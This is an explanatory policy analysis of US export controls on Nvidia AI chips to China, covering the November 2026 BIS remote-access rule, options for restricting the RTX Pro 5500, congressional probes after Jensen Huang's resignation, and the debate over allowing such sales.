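Haslam (2026) wrote in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* that the rule BIS released in mid-November is meant to stop companies from using data centres abroad to get round the limits on physical chips. BIS issued it as an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments and can still be revised.

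EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) summarised the terms, in force since 19 November. Exporters need a licence to send covered chips to a data centre that could provide substantial computing capacity to companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a list of countries under US arms embargoes that includes China. BIS also extended its country-based licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing an "unacceptable risk of diversion".

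Unless BIS approves more, the rule limits such companies to a total processing performance of 12 million per data centre or group of linked data centres. That equals about 760 H200s. To rent the million H100s that the Institute for Progress had projected for the end of 2026, Chinese companies would have to spread their work over about 1,300 unconnected data centres. Facilities that already serve them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain licences. Systems that recommend products or videos may qualify for an exemption if the operator meets reporting and due-diligence conditions. This exemption could matter a good deal to ByteDance.

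The rule does not appear to restrict direct sales of the RTX Pro 5500 to China, because it applies to "covered advanced computing items" and a card below the thresholds in 3A090 is presumably not one. By the same reasoning, a Chinese company could put RTX Pro 5500 cards in a Malaysian data centre. If the card's total processing performance turned out to be over 4,800, exporting it to either country would require a licence.

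The rule probably affects the card more by pushing companies that lose access to rented chips to buy at home than it does directly. Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that Nvidia was telling customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients, so some data centres may turn those clients away before BIS makes them. President Trump then went further than the rule at a White House briefing on 20 November, saying "We're not allowing data centers to go into other countries" and promising "tremendous penalties", but he gave no details and said he had not yet briefed his officials. Beijing called the controls "economic coercion".

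### How could Washington stop the card?

BIS could restrict the sales most quickly by letter. It can write to a company and require a licence for a particular product from that day, without publishing the letter, consulting anyone or changing the thresholds. When it did this with the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia had to write off billions of dollars because it had already made the chips. In December 2026 Nvidia had made few RTX Pro 5500s and could sell those elsewhere, so a letter now would cost it much less than one in the summer of 2027.

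BIS could also lower the threshold of 4,800 or remove the exemption for chips that aren't meant for data centres. Either change would extend the controls to many gaming cards, and BIS would have to decide whether to license those too.

Congress is slower, but it had two proposals under way in November. *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes a proposed amendment to the Senate's version of the annual defence authorisation bill. It would ban exports of certain very powerful chips to countries of concern and require security mechanisms that reveal whether someone has diverted a chip. The ban would probably not cover the RTX Pro 5500, which Nvidia has designed to be weak enough to export.

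The security mechanisms could cause more trouble, even if the law applied only to stronger chips. In 2025 the CAC cited American proposals for location checks when it summoned Nvidia over the H20. If Congress required such checks, the CAC would have a stronger argument against Nvidia's products, and Beijing might reject the card even if Washington hadn't restricted it.

The other proposal has passed the House of Representatives. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat on the House China committee, steered it through and wants the Senate to pass it before Congress finishes its work in December, according to EconoTimes' *US lawmaker seeks tighter chip export controls over Nvidia concerns* (2026). He gave no bill number, but it may be the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 and which would let BIS regulate the remote use of chips directly. The November rule controls where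 exporters may send the hardware, so such a law would give the policy a firmer legal basis, but it would not affect a card installed in China.

### What did Jensen Huang's resignation change?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's CEO and strongest advocate in Washington, resigned on 12 November. He had pushed for years to keep access to the Chinese market and had close ties to Trump, who took him to China in May. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026), a Reuters story, said his departure could have far-reaching consequences for export policy.

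He resigned after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought Nvidia chips. American authorities suspect her of spying for China, which Beijing denies, and have investigated whether Megaspeed helped Chinese companies obtain restricted chips. According to Trump, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, said he had no idea that she was a spy.

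The affair is relevant to the card because it gave lawmakers a new reason to distrust the advice behind the existing policy. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee, told reporters that Huang had been one of the strongest opponents of export controls and that the news "shines a whole new light on that discussion". Mollenkamp reported that leaders of both parties had demanded answers. But the merits of an argument for selling chips don't depend on who made it, and nobody has shown that Huang's relationship changed any export decision.

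Within days, several committees had asked for testimony or documents.

| Who asked | What they wanted | Date they set |
|---|---|---|
| Republican chairs of three House committees (China, Foreign Affairs, Intelligence) | Closed-door interviews with Huang and Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel | 1 and 2 December |
| Chair of House Foreign Affairs | Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, at a hearing | 3 December |
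| Chair of Senate Banking | Huang and Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, at separate hearings | 3 and 10 December |
| Senior Democrats on House Judiciary and Foreign Affairs | Records on the Megaspeed investigation | 1 December |

These are the dates the lawmakers requested, and they don't show who appeared. Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings* also reported an investigation by the senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees. On 2 December, Scripps News' *Nvidia chip sales to China put commerce secretary under Senate scrutiny* (2026) reported that senators would question Lutnick.

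Much of the dispute over Megaspeed concerns whether officials treated a large Nvidia customer leniently. The Democrats asked whether Nvidia had contacted investigators and whether anyone had halted the inquiry. The Justice and Commerce departments replied that Commerce opened the case in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June, they said, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, BIS agents inspected the company's Singapore site, and the Justice Department took over the case. EconoTimes noted that the departments' statement did not allege wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials.

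These inquiries could affect the RTX Pro 5500, though none is about it, because they put pressure on the officials who decide whether it needs a licence. Lutnick and Kessler would find it hard to explain to a hostile committee why they had done nothing about Chinese orders for more than six million cards, and acting against the card would be an easy way to look strict. The pressure is unlikely to end when control of Congress changes hands in January, because members of both parties want tighter limits.

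### Is the 25 per cent payment legal?

On 3 December, Shilov (2026) reported in *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees* that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on House Foreign Affairs, had attacked the government's share of H200 sales. "They were trying to do something illegal," Meeks said. He also questioned Nvidia's donation to Trump's White House ballroom. Shilov put the donation at $25 billion, which must be a mistake, since Krishnamoorthi put it at about $25 million.

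The constitutional argument rests on Article I, which forbids any tax or duty on goods exported from a state. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour tax as it applied to exports. Congress had presented the tax as a charge for using the ports, but the justices gave little weight to that label and looked at what the tax did. Separately, the Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging fees for licence applications.

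The administration responds that it taxes the H200s on their way into the US, and that import taxes are legal. The exemptions for chips used in the US weaken this defence. If nearly all the chips subject to the duty are bound for China, a judge might well call the duty an export tax.

Someone would have to sue first, and Nvidia has little reason to challenge a payment that bought it access to a market. The RTX Pro 5500 is mostly outside this dispute, because Nvidia can ship an exempt card from Asia without bringing it through the US. A ruling against the payment could still affect the card's prospects. The administration has presented the 25 per cent as part of what America gets for allowing the sales, and there is less political support in Washington for selling a card that earns the Treasury nothing.

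### Should the US allow the sales?

Nvidia's complaint about "outdated US export controls" is partly that its data-centre chips have become several times faster since 2023, when BIS chose the 4,800 threshold to catch the best chips of that period. A card that would have been powerful then is now far behind what American companies use. Critics answer that the thresholds were meant to stay fixed, to hold China at one level while American companies moved ahead, so a growing gap means that the policy is working.

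Nvidia's more important argument is that Chinese developers who can't buy its chips will learn to use Huawei's, and Huawei will then have a complete alternative to sell around the world. Most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, which runs on its chips. Lutnick made a similar argument in July 2025, when he said the US should sell China enough for its developers to become addicted to American technology.

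Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has been among the most prominent opponents of the sales. In his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he argued that China could match American AI only if it obtained millions of chips, and that well-enforced export controls were the main way to prevent this. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he dismissed the argument that sales spread American technology, comparing it to selling North Korea nuclear weapons and boasting that an American company had made the casings. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and would gain commercially from the controls he recommends, while Nvidia would gain from being allowed to sell.

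Supporters of the sales can fairly reply that Amodei's argument is about chips for training the most powerful models, and the RTX Pro 5500 is poorly suited to that. But inference, which means running finished models, now carries risks too. Companies use it to run large numbers of agents and to generate the practice answers that new models learn from. BIS cited military programs, cyber operations and disinformation as reasons for limiting remote access to chips, and all of these use inference.

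In a letter of 12 November, senators who want tighter limits cited estimates that China's best AI is six to nine months behind America's, a lead they consider worth protecting. Nvidia's supporters think a gap that small after four years of controls suggests that the controls achieve little.

A newer objection comes from American customers. The RTX Pro 5500 uses processors that Nvidia would otherwise put in the RTX 5090, and TechRadar calculated that each one earns about 5.7 times the gaming card's launch price in a Chinese bulk order. RTX 5090s have become hard to find. In October a leaker claimed that Nvidia would reserve all future GB202 processors for professional cards. Jeff Fisher, an Nvidia executive, replied that the RTX 5090 had not been discontinued but acknowledged that supply was tight. Exporters of H200s must certify that their Chinese sales will not delay American orders, but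 exporters of cards that need no licence don't have to certify anything. However, the shortage mostly hurts gamers and small developers, and the card competes much less with the chips that American AI companies buy.

The dispute depends largely on what Huawei would do if the US blocked the card. For the next year or so, Huawei would probably do nothing different, because it reportedly already sells every AI chip it can make. A Chinese company that was refused an RTX Pro 5500 would therefore mostly go without, and blocking the card would reduce China's computing power. Nvidia's argument is stronger over the longer term, because Huawei and its suppliers will build more factories if they are sure of customers. But Beijing has been giving them that assurance since 2025 by steering companies towards domestic chips, and it can do so whether or not Washington allows this card. The sales might keep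 some Chinese engineers on CUDA for a few more years, but they are unlikely to persuade Beijing to stop looking for a replacement.
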